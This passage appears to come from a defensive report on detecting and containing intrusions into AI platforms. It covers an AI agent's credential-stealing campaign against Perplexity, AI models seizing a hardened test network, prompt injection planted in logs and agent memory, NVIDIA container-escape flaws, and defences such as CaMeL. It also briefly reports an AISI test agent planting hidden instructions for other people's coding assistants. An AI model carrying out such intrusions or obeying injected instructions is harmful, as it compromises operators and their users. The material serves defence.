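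Other fast attacks take longer. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that some attacks in the Storm-0940 campaign gained privileged access to cloud infrastructure in under three hours, though most attempts failed. CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion detection and response, measures an earlier interval, the time defenders have to repair a published flaw. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports CrowdStrike's finding that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with a public demonstration came within 48 hours of disclosure. Both companies' figures come from attacks they happened to observe, and both sell products that promise a faster response.

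Dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and its discovery, can be long even when each step takes minutes. Elastic dates the campaign that reached Hugging Face, which began outside the company's systems, from roughly 9 to 13 July. AISI took about three days to discover what its own test agents were doing, even though it is well informed and was running dangerous tests on purpose. Faster containment tools alone would have helped little in either case, because most of the time passed before anyone acted on an alert.

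### An attack that failed at Perplexity

Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, disclosed in December 2026 that an AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to steal cloud credentials from it. The agent's operator wanted access to two advanced AI models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers.

The operator created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and explored quietly. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and Perplexity's own agent platform, Perplexity Computer, flagged the activity in the application logs and alerted the security team. The attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediate addresses, switching to a new account whenever it reached a request limit. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) notes that no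 single account showed the full extent of the probing. Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026) describes how Perplexity's system had to group the accounts by the internet addresses, email domains and outside servers they shared. A per-account limit would have been a weak detector, since every account could stay below it.

Two ordinary controls stopped the attack. The first checked where Perplexity's servers were about to connect. The agent tried to trick a link-opening feature into visiting the cloud's metadata service, which also gave the Hugging Face agents temporary credentials. Among other tricks, it used a web name that pointed to a harmless address during the security check and to an internal one moments later. This failed because Perplexity checks the address at the moment of connection. The second control was authorisation, under which the servers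 refused requests for administrator rights and for other users' data. The agent also guessed the names of more than 3,300 secret files in cloud storage, but all 3,681 lookups failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

These controls mattered more than the alert, which came on 2 November, at least five days after the first accounts were created. Without the sudden flood of requests, the attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. If one of the quiet attempts had succeeded, detection would have come after the theft. This account comes entirely from Perplexity, which sells the product it credits with the detection.

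The agent was using the same approach against two other companies with weaker controls. Perplexity learned of them from the attacker's files, which it found on an exposed server, and warned both on 4 November. At one, someone had deleted a customer's credential from the current version of a code repository, but it remained in the history and still worked. The agent used it to take over the customer's workspace. At the other, the agent installed a program that contacted the attacker's server about 1,000 times in 15 hours, or roughly once every 54 seconds. Flow records can expose this pattern even when they don't show what was sent.

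The agent also marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later used 19 of them as starting points for new attempts. A blocked attempt is therefore worth investigating before the attacker builds on it.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security settings and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the targeted part of the network in every completed run (11 of 11 and 12 of 12), as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

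Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the machines in AISI's test ran automated protection software, but no security team watched the network and no person or AI system responded to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the attacking models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that helps protect credentials.

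The result is still bad news for operators who rely only on well-configured machines and automated protection. It doesn't show how the models would fare against people who respond to an intrusion. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, which would give an alert team many chances to intervene. But the models had no reason to hide, and one that tried to avoid detection might be slower or choose different methods. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show a model can evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

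### Language models that sort the alerts

Language models could help with triage because they can read thousands of alerts and connect those that belong to one attack. The evidence from recent incidents is mixed. Perplexity's system escalated the probing, but Hugging Face's rated a real intrusion too low. Two incidents are too few to estimate an error rate, and they don't show how often a model raises false alarms when there is no attack.

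Elastic's evidence has a similar gap. Elastic used mock data to replay the Hugging Face intrusion through its triage tool, which combined the scattered alerts into an account of the attack. Elastic reports no error rates. Replaying a known attack can show that a tool can connect the right alerts, but not how often it would combine harmless alerts into a convincing but false account of an attack.

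The base-rate calculation shows roughly how accurate a language model must be to filter alerts. Suppose the model receives the single sensor's 99 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 94 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. A small team could investigate these 194 alerts, a great improvement on 10,099. But the model would have dismissed five real alerts, and if those were the only signs of a second, quieter intrusion, nobody would investigate it. The model also isn't an independent second sensor, because it works from the first sensor's alerts and misses whatever that sensor misses.

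Attackers can write some of the text that a triage model reads. Logs contain file names, account names, web requests and dataset descriptions, and any of these could include an instruction to treat the activity as an authorised test. This is indirect prompt injection against the defender's own software. ETV Bharat reports that an agent in AISI's July tests attempted the same technique on other targets, trying to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. A triage model is more exposed than a coding assistant because it is used to read text from suspected attackers. If it runs on another company's service, it may also refuse to analyse the malicious code, as happened to Hugging Face during its investigation.

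The safest arrangement is to let the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it below a fixed minimum. The system should page a person whenever someone uses a decoy credential or an unexplained cluster administrator appears, whatever the model concludes. The model should also have no credentials that an attacker could exploit by planting instructions. Operators can test their detection by staging harmless imitation attacks, some with misleading text in the logs, and timing how long each alert takes to reach a person outside working hours.

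## How is a compromised machine or service cut off while the rest keeps running?

Once an alert reaches the right person, the next step is to contain the intruder. On an AI platform, the usual aim is to cut off a few machines while the others keep answering users. Operators who can't tell how far an intrusion has spread may shut down everything. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns of this "excessive system-wide suspension" and includes containment among the criteria in its framework for AI incidents.

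### Three cuts that have to agree

A compromised server can do harm by running the intruder's programs, exchanging data with other machines, and holding credentials that other services accept. Isolating it therefore requires stopping those programs, blocking its network connections, and revoking its credentials.

| Cut | What the defender does | What the intruder keeps if only this cut is missing |
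|---|---|---|
| Computation | Pauses the server's programs and sends it no new requests | Programs that can erase evidence, or resume work if someone lifts the block |
| Network | Blocks the server's connections | A way out for any program the defender failed to pause |
| Identity | Makes other services reject the server's credentials | Copies of those credentials, which work from any other machine |

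The identity cut is the easiest to forget because a firewall seems to have solved the problem. A firewall around a compromised worker stops that worker from connecting to a database, but an attacker can still use a copy of the worker's token from a machine that isn't blocked, and the database will accept it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared stolen credentials and worked from outside the company, so blocking one worker would have hindered them very little.

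A stolen token can also keep working after it is cancelled, until it expires. Many tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, and many services check only those two things, not whether the identity system has cancelled the token. If tokens last an hour and the defender discovers the theft at a random point in that hour, the intruder has 30 minutes left on average. At the pace noze gives for the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the intruder could take about 160 actions in that time.

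Shorter token lifetimes shrink this window, but they make every service depend more heavily on the identity system. With five-minute tokens, a six-minute identity outage stops every service. Alternatively, services can check a list of cancelled tokens or reject all tokens issued before a chosen time. Either way, an intruder who still controls the server can request a new token when the old one fails, so the defender must stop the server from collecting new credentials at about the same time as cancelling the old ones.

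### How far one credential reaches

How much disruption revoking a credential causes depends on how many programs share it. A credential graph shows this. Each point is a machine, an account or a cluster, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take control of the second. Everything that can be reached by following the arrows from a point is its blast radius.

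Take a company with four clusters of 20 machines each. A worker in cluster A can read the password of an administrative account, and that account manages all four clusters:

worker → shared account → clusters A, B, C and D → 80 machines

The company now replaces the shared account with one account per cluster and lets the worker read only the account for its own:

worker → account A → cluster A → 20 machines

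The blast radius has fallen from 80 machines to 20. The team also has less reason to hesitate before cancelling account A, because doing so interrupts the management of only one cluster, where cancelling the shared account would have interrupted all four.

A single forgotten arrow in the graph can undo much of the benefit of splitting an account. If someone left a backup token for cluster C on a machine in cluster A, the worker's blast radius is 40 machines, even though the list of accounts hasn't changed. If the four new passwords are in one stored secret that the worker can read, the radius is 80 again, the same as before the split. At Hugging Face, the shared connector credential was one of many keys in a single stored secret. After splitting such an account, a defender should recompute the whole graph instead of counting the new accounts.

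### Quarantining one inference server

Suppose an intruder can run commands inside one inference server, which is one of 100 identical copies, or replicas, in a Kubernetes cluster. The defender wants to keep the server for examination, so deleting it is out of the question for now. A workable procedure looks like this:

1. Stop new work. Kubernetes uses labels, short tags attached to each container's record, to decide which replicas receive requests. If the defender changes the suspect server's label, the requests go elsewhere while the server stays in place.
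2. Freeze its programs. The machine's operating system can pause every program in a container without erasing its memory.
3. Block its traffic, apart from a connection for the investigators.
4. Revoke its credentials.
5. Copy its memory and disk.
6. Replace it from a clean image, the packaged copy of the software from which Kubernetes starts a container.

Kubernetes network rules can only allow traffic, so a new rule that allows none doesn't override an older rule that allows some. The defender has to remove the labels that the older rule applies to. Some networking software also lets open connections continue after the rules change, and an intruder's command channel is likely to be one of them. During ordinary maintenance, an operator would let requests in progress finish, but here the answers come from a server under someone else's control, so it is safer to drop those requests and have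 the gateway send them to another replica.

Revoking a compromised server's credential is difficult because replicas of one service usually share an account, so deleting the account would stop the healthy replicas too. The defender can create a new account, move the healthy replicas to it in batches and then delete the old one, but the stolen credential keeps working in the meantime. Kubernetes normally ties a container's token to the container and rejects the token once the container is gone, so preserving the container for examination keeps its token alive. The defender must therefore also remove the account's permissions, though services outside the cluster may still accept the token until it expires.

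Copying memory takes the longest, about 17 minutes for one terabyte of main memory at one gigabyte per second. An ordinary memory copy leaves out the accelerators' own memory. Capturing accelerator memory requires tools that work with the accelerator's driver, and restarting the server erases that memory.

The replacement may arrive sooner than the defender would like. When the label changes in step 1, Kubernetes notices that a replica is missing and tries to start another from the same image, with the same account and the same weakness that let the intruder in. The team should hold the replacement back until it has checked the image and closed the way in. It also needs somewhere to put the new server, since the quarantined one still occupies its accelerators. (Full rebuilding after an intrusion is a larger job.)

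### The order of the steps

A defender can largely reconcile CoSAI's advice to copy evidence first with Microsoft's advice to contain first, because early containment need not destroy evidence. Changing a label, freezing a program or blocking a connection can be done within seconds and leaves memory intact. The defender can then copy the evidence before deleting, restarting or reinstalling anything, since those steps do not preserve memory.

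Where possible, defenders should freeze a compromised program before blocking its network access, because some malicious programs erase themselves when they lose contact with their operator, and a frozen program can't react. If the server runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor can pause the whole virtual machine at once, including anything the intruder has hidden from its operating system. Freezing a container, however, relies on the host's operating system, so if the intruder controls that, defenders should quarantine the whole host machine.

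These steps are slow if people first have to find out who has the authority to order them. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an AI engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers give advice. CoSAI also wants the team to document every containment action and keep a chain of custody, a record of who has handled each piece of evidence. The log of actions also helps during the incident, because a team that has changed forty labels and six firewall rules in ten minutes needs to know which unusual activity it caused itself.

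### Cutting everything at once or watching first

An intruder with several footholds will notice the loss of one. The technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, in the passage that Willison quotes, notes how quickly AI agents replace a path that has failed. Removing footholds one by one gives such an intruder time to open new ones, so there is a case for finding them all first and then cutting them off together.

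A team rarely finds all of an intruder's footholds. The agents at Hugging Face had containers on eleven nodes. If a team had an independent 90% chance of finding each container, it would find all eleven only 31% of the time (0.9^11). Delaying the cutoff to search longer improves the odds, but it also gives the intruder more time to work. It is usually better to cut off something the footholds share, such as the account that creates the containers or their route to the internet, because that can also disable containers the team hasn't found.

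Watching an intruder before cutting them off makes sense when they can do little irreversible harm in the next few minutes and the team still doesn't know how they got in. It makes much less sense when the intruder is near model weights, signing keys or customer data.

Defenders can also slow an intruder down without cutting the machine off completely. If a network rule limits outgoing traffic from the model store to 10 megabytes per second, copying an 810-gigabyte set of weights takes 22.5 hours instead of minutes, which gives the team time to investigate. A speed limit protects only large files, because a password is a few dozen bytes long and leaves just as fast as before. The limit also has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined, since an intruder with 50 machines, each with its own limit of 10 megabytes per second, could copy the weights in 27 minutes.

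### How strong is the wall around the intruder?

Quarantining a container isolates an intruder only if they are still inside it. The risk that they have escaped depends on what the container shares with its neighbours.

| Boundary | What is separate | What is still shared | What can let an intruder through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (one running program) | Memory | The operating system, and any files and connections the user account allows | Loose permissions, or a flaw in the operating system |
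| Container | The program's view of files, other programs and the network | The kernel, which is the central part of the operating system | A kernel flaw, a generous setting, or a helper program with administrator rights |
| Micro-virtual-machine | A small kernel of its own | The hypervisor and the physical machine | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices it provides |
| Separate hardware | Processor, memory and disk | The network, the management system and often credentials | A flaw or stolen credential in one of those |

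A micro-virtual-machine is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and typically holds one container or a small group. It offers a much stronger boundary than a container, with moderate overhead for ordinary software. Accelerators make it less convenient because the hypervisor usually has to assign it a whole chip or a hardware partition of one, which slows startup and makes sharing harder. AI platforms therefore have a practical reason to stay with containers, even though containers with accelerators have had a poor security record.

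A container needs drivers and files from outside it to use an NVIDIA chip, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually supplies them. The toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights while handling files that came with the container. In September 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported a flaw in it (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit checked a location inside the container and used it a moment later, and a malicious container could change what was there in between. The attacker could then read all of the host's files and use that access to take control of the host. According to Wiz, over 35% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software.

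NVIDIA released a corrected version, 1.16.2, on 26 September. In *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, told users to install it immediately. The fix was incomplete, so operators who had patched promptly were still exposed to a bypass, CVE-2025-23359, which NVIDIA closed in version 1.17.4. Wiz withheld the technical details until then. It found the flaw exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers.

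The flaw also affected gVisor, a sandbox from Google that handles most of a container's system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. gVisor is a stronger boundary than an ordinary container, but the toolkit ran on the host side of that boundary and could place the host's files inside the sandbox. Wiz found that the last step, taking over the host, needed adjusting on some systems.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second escape, from 2025. One of the toolkit's setup programs ran on the host with administrator rights and accepted settings from the container's image, so whoever made the image could make the program run their code. NVIDIA fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in toolkit version 1.17.8, and operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the setup step. Sources differ on which versions of the GPU Operator, the NVIDIA software that installs the toolkit on Kubernetes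 clusters, are safe. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as vulnerable, while AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists it as the fix. Operators can avoid this question by checking the version of the toolkit itself. *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), AWS's advisory for its own version of Linux, covers another flaw in a different toolkit setup step.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records another flaw in the toolkit, published on 1 July 2026 with a severity of 8.5 out of 10. The toolkit again leaves a gap between checking something and using it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw, and no workaround meets the company's standards.

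In both escapes that Wiz explains, a trusted helper crossed the container boundary on the attacker's behalf, while the kernel's separation between running containers held. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, but NVIDIA's patches confirm the flaws, and the advice follows from how the flaws worked. If the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container is still confined to that virtual machine unless they also get past the hypervisor.

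How these flaws work also affects what a defender should quarantine. Both take effect when a container starts from an image the attacker controls, so an intruder who can only run commands inside an inference server that the operator built would first have to get another image started. If the intruder may have done so on a machine with an old toolkit, the defender should assume that the machine itself is compromised and isolate all of it. Rules about which images may start on a cluster therefore help contain an intrusion as well as prevent one. Hugging Face tightened its rules as part of its response to the July intrusion, although the agents in that case didn't need a software flaw to escape their container. They only needed permission to start another container with full access to its host.

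### What is different in an AI cluster

Wiz set out to learn whether a shared accelerator could leak one customer's models or prompts to another, but put that question aside when the toolkit proved to be an easier target. The software around the chip was therefore the weaker barrier, and Wiz did not establish how well the chip itself keeps customers separate.

Programs can share an accelerator in two main ways. With time-slicing, they take turns on the whole chip. This spreads the cost of the chip, but one program can use up the memory or crash the chip for all the others, so it is a poor way to contain an intruder. With hardware partitioning, each program gets a fixed share of the chip's memory and computing units. NVIDIA's version divides some chips into as many as seven partitions. If seven customers each have one, a defender can stop the program in one partition while the other six customers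 keep working, provided the intruder is confined to that program. All seven partitions still depend on the same driver and firmware. If either is suspect, the operator has to take the whole chip out of service, which cuts off the other six customers too. The operator also has to clear a partition's memory before anyone else uses it.

Disconnecting a large AI machine is harder than disconnecting an ordinary server because it is on several networks. One carries users' requests, another connects the machine to storage, a third lets administrators restart it remotely, and a fourth links the accelerators at very high speed. The accelerator network commonly uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving either operating system in each transfer. This makes transfers fast, but it also means the traffic bypasses a firewall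 in the operating system. Kubernetes network rules normally cover only a container's ordinary connection, not an additional high-speed one.

A defender can block a machine in the firewall and confirm that it no longer answers, yet leave it able to exchange data with every other machine in the training cluster. The block has to be where the intruder can't remove it and the traffic can't avoid it, generally at the switch. The operator can disable the machine's port there or move it to a separate partition of the high-speed network. To test the cut, the operator can list all the machine's network connections and try each one from a neighbouring machine.

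Cutting off one machine usually interrupts the whole training job it belongs to. In the usual method, each accelerator works on a different batch of data, and after each step they all combine their results before any of them continues. If one machine disappears, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Suppose a job uses 1,024 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. An unplanned quarantine loses 15 minutes of work on average. If waiting and restarting take 10 minutes each, removing one machine loses 35 minutes on 1,024 accelerators, or about 600 accelerator-hours.

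A checkpoint saved just before removing a compromised machine may be worthless, even though it avoids most of the lost work. The accelerators combine their results after every step, so the machine has been contributing to the weights on all of them for as long as the intruder has controlled it. Isolating the machine stops further contributions but doesn't remove the earlier ones. The team has to go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion, so old checkpoints are worth keeping, but the team can't tell which one to use unless it can date the intrusion.

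### How many replicas can go

Inference is easier to keep running, since replicas work independently and the others can take over the requests of one that is removed. Spare capacity limits how many replicas the operator can quarantine. If 100 replicas run at 70% load, they handle as many requests as 70 replicas at full load, so the operator can quarantine at most 30 without refusing requests.

Service slows well before that point. In the simplest textbook queue model, where requests arrive at random and each replica serves them one at a time, average response time is proportional to 1 / (1 − load). Real inference servers handle many requests at once, so the figures below show only the general pattern.

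| Replicas quarantined | Load on each of the rest | Response time compared with normal | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1× | None |
| 10 | 78% | 1.4× | None |
| 20 | 88% | 2.4× | None |
| 29 | 99% | 21× | None |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | None at first |
| 40 | Over capacity | – | 14% |

If 100 replicas are running at 70% load and the operator wants to keep each one below 85%, 83 must stay in service and 17 can be quarantined. For *N* replicas at load *u* and a highest acceptable load *m*, the number available for quarantine is *N*(1 − *u*/*m*), rounded down. This number changes with load over the day, and at an evening peak of 80% the same 100 replicas can spare only five.

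Quarantine seldom removes replicas one at a time. If each machine holds four replicas and the defender has to isolate whole machines, 17 spare replicas cover the loss of only four machines. If a model is so large that one replica spans two machines, isolating either machine takes out the whole replica and leaves the other machine idle. Once the operator starts refusing requests, users and their software try again, which raises the load further.

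Some measures free capacity in advance. CoSAI's containment measures include limits on how often each user may send requests and restrictions on high-risk features. Its recovery measures include switching to an alternative system. A smaller model that can serve the least demanding requests would be one such alternative. An operator who has never tried this switch will not know how many replicas it frees.

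### Isolation decided in advance

When attackers move as fast as those Microsoft described at the internet provider, some machines or services have to be cut off without waiting for anyone's approval. The operator decides beforehand which alerts trigger which actions, and software carries them out.

Automatic isolation is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected loss it causes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that immediate isolation would prevent, and *C* the loss from isolating something healthy. The condition is then *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*).

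A single alert threshold for all automatic actions is a poor idea, because the costs of a mistake and of a delay vary by action. Suppose that isolating a healthy replica costs $50 in lost capacity and staff time, and that waiting for a person during a real intrusion would cost $5,000. The software should then isolate the replica on any alert with more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the action is to shut down the whole service, and a mistake would cost $500,000 and a delay $1 million, the alert needs more than about a 33% chance of being real. These prices are invented, and a real operator will know the cost of a mistaken action much better than the cost of a delay.

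A strict sensor of the kind discussed earlier might raise 10 false alarms a day. If each alarm quarantines a single replica for an hour, fewer than one replica is out of service by mistake on average, and users of a 100-replica service will not notice. Disconnecting a whole cluster for each alarm would cause 10 outages a day, and the company's engineers would switch the system off within a week.

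An outsider who learns what triggers automatic isolation can deliberately trigger it on healthy replicas, causing an outage without compromising anything. In the example above, 31 well-chosen false alarms would force the operator to refuse requests. Triggers should therefore be events that an outsider can't easily produce. The use of a decoy credential is a better trigger than a suspicious prompt or alarming text in a file name, which anyone can produce, because an outsider would have to find the credential first.

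The operator can also cap the number of automatic quarantines, say at 17, and page someone long before the total reaches the cap. But an attacker could use up all 17 with false alarms and then break into an eighteenth server. Once the cap is reached, the software should restrict servers in a way that doesn't reduce capacity. A good candidate is blocking outgoing internet connections from every inference server, though ideally the operator has already done this, since a server that only answers requests from a gateway doesn't need to open connections to the internet.

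The isolating software is a tempting target because it can disconnect any machine in the cluster. It should have permission to change labels, add blocks and suspend accounts, but not to start containers, read secrets or lift a quarantine. An intruder who took it over could then cause an outage but couldn't use it to spread. Even so, someone who controlled the control plane could switch the software off or undo its work.

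CoSAI recommends drills that test containment procedures and measure how long they take. For automatic isolation, the most informative drill is probably to quarantine a healthy replica at the busiest hour. The team then checks whether the replica's old credentials still work from another machine, and whether a neighbouring machine can still reach it over their old connections.

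## How is a hijacked AI agent isolated from its tools, memory and other agents?

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider takes over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, without compromising the server it runs on. Quarantining the server stops the agent, but anything the agent has already written to memory or sent to other agents remains, and the same instructions can take over the agent that replaces it.

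Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and has to judge which parts to obey. Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved material, and filters remove some of those instructions, but neither defense is guaranteed to stop an attack.

Integrity checks don't detect the takeover. The hashes of the weights, serving software and configuration match because the attacker changed none of those files. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hijacked agent needs no extra privileges, since it already has its user's. The defender has to examine what the agent read and what it did next.

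### Where the attacker's influence remains

An agent's context, the text it is working from in the current session, normally disappears when the session ends, but its long-term memory remains. Many agents save notes about users and past tasks, then search them when a new request seems related. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

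Each place the influence can reach needs its own response:

| Place | Freeze | Revoke | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The session, before its next tool call | Tokens issued for the session | Nothing: save a copy and start a new session |
| Long-term memory | New entries, and the use of suspect ones | The agent's right to write to memory | Suspect entries and any summaries made from them |
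| Retrieved documents | The suspect document, so that searches no longer return it | Upload rights of the account that added it | The search index |
| Files the agent wrote | Programs that read or run those files | The agent's write access | The files, to earlier versions |
| Messages to other agents | Undelivered messages, and the agents that received earlier ones | The right to call other agents | Whatever the recipients wrote after reading them |
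| Emails, payments and other outside actions | Anything still pending | The tool's credentials | Often nothing: staff must cancel or correct each action |

The defender should block a hijacked agent's tool calls at the tool connector, the program that carries out the agent's requests. The connector can refuse every call even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop, which it may do if the attacker's text contains instructions to continue. Each agent needs its own connector credential so that the defender can revoke one without stopping the other agents. The defender should also look for scheduled tasks and helper agents that the hijacked agent started, since these can continue after its session ends.

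*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining a suspect item and recording its lineage, meaning where it came from and what the agent derived from it, before deleting anything. A rollback covers only the derived items that the team has found. If a poisoned note led to 25 others and the team finds 20, repairing all 20 still leaves five in use.

### Rolling back a memory

The simplest repair is to restore a copy of the whole memory from before the injection. That discards everything the agent has legitimately learned since, and it requires the team to know when the injection happened.

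Selective deletion keeps more, but how much more depends on how the agent writes its notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on ten long conversations with a system that records which messages each note came from. When the system summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the notes, because one deleted message invalidated the entire summary. When it summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8%, almost exactly the 3.9% expected by chance (1 − 0.99^4). Before the system rebuilt its notes, its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message notes. An operator who wants a repairable memory should therefore have the agent write notes that each cover only a few messages.

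Agents are unreliable at cleaning their own memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. The researchers planted malicious content through an ordinary task, then gave the agent a later task that might trigger it. Separately, they asked the agent to repair its memory without telling it which entry was bad.

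The malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful outcome in 50.3%. Where it persisted, the agent removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time, but did so while keeping all the required legitimate memories only 56.1% of the time. Deleting too much was more common than failing to deal with the malicious content. Results also depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent program. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, repair succeeded in 93% of cases under one agent program and 24% under another. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination and relied largely on a language model to judge the outcomes. Its judgements agreed with those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

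A defender can use records of where each memory entry came from to identify the bad ones. *PurgeBench*, a test that accompanies *memorywire* (2026), plants 30 malicious entries in a memory and scores the repair from 0 to 1, where both doing nothing and wiping the whole memory score 0. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because the entries were plausible false statements. Records of each entry's origin helped most. The developers of the record format also designed the test, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

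Few developers have addressed recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and found none that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### Narrow permissions for tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and email the summary to a colleague. The agent needs permission to read that report and send one message to that colleague within the next few minutes. If it has only those rights, an injection hidden in the report could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent search the user's mailbox or write to a stranger. An agent with standing permission to read all mail and send to anyone could be made to do both. Permissions that an agent passes to a helper should be no broader than its own and expire no later, so that revoking the agent's rights also stops the helper.

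Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The result depends on the permission system, not on how well the model resists. On ordinary tasks, the restrictions reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving some of the blocked actions.

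Permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the task needs. An agent that must email customers will have permission to email them, even when an attacker decides what the message says.

### CaMeL: separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

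1. The planner, a language model that sees the user's request but not the channel, writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and reads the channel. It doesn't show the messages to the planner.
3. A second language model, the quarantined reader, extracts the address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may see it.
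5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the operator's security policies to the labels and either allows the call or refuses it.

An injection in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the planner never reads the channel. It can still cause the reader to return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the message to the wrong person. The labels show that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can refuse to send anything to it. Without such policies, CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but not the data those actions use.

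The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) say evaluations show that CaMeL is much more secure than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and a related benchmark but scored only 31.0% on usefulness. It reports that its own system blocked 94.3% of attacks, scored 95.1% on usefulness and took 4.3 seconds per run, compared with 26.6 for CaMeL.

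The two accounts agree about CaMeL's security but disagree about its drawbacks. Some of the disagreement may come from how the testers prepared the tools. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions, as the original CaMeL evaluation had, and a test without them would make CaMeL look less useful than it is. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences, and attributes this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined reader.

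CaMeL's planner also has to commit to a plan in advance, but some tasks reveal their next step only when the agent reads something. Better preparation can't remove this limitation, and Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures on ordinary tasks to it. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planners seem to anticipate more of what they will find.

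Later work has also found gaps in the checks themselves. CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time. If a policy requires approval before anyone isolates a machine, an agent handling a security alert can finish a long analysis and fail only at the last step, because its plan didn't include asking for approval. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks every path through the plan before any of it runs and returns a faulty plan to the planner for repair. It approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

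The labels can miss an indirect influence, as Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" only if an untrusted email contains a certain word. The value depends on the email even though the program copied nothing from it, and CaMeL's interpreter may still label the value as trusted.

### How an injection spreads between agents

Many systems use one agent to coordinate several specialised ones. Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with three agents. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about the applicants, and both agents treated the instruction as data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put a summary into a request for a notification agent to send to a colleague. The notification agent read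 the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

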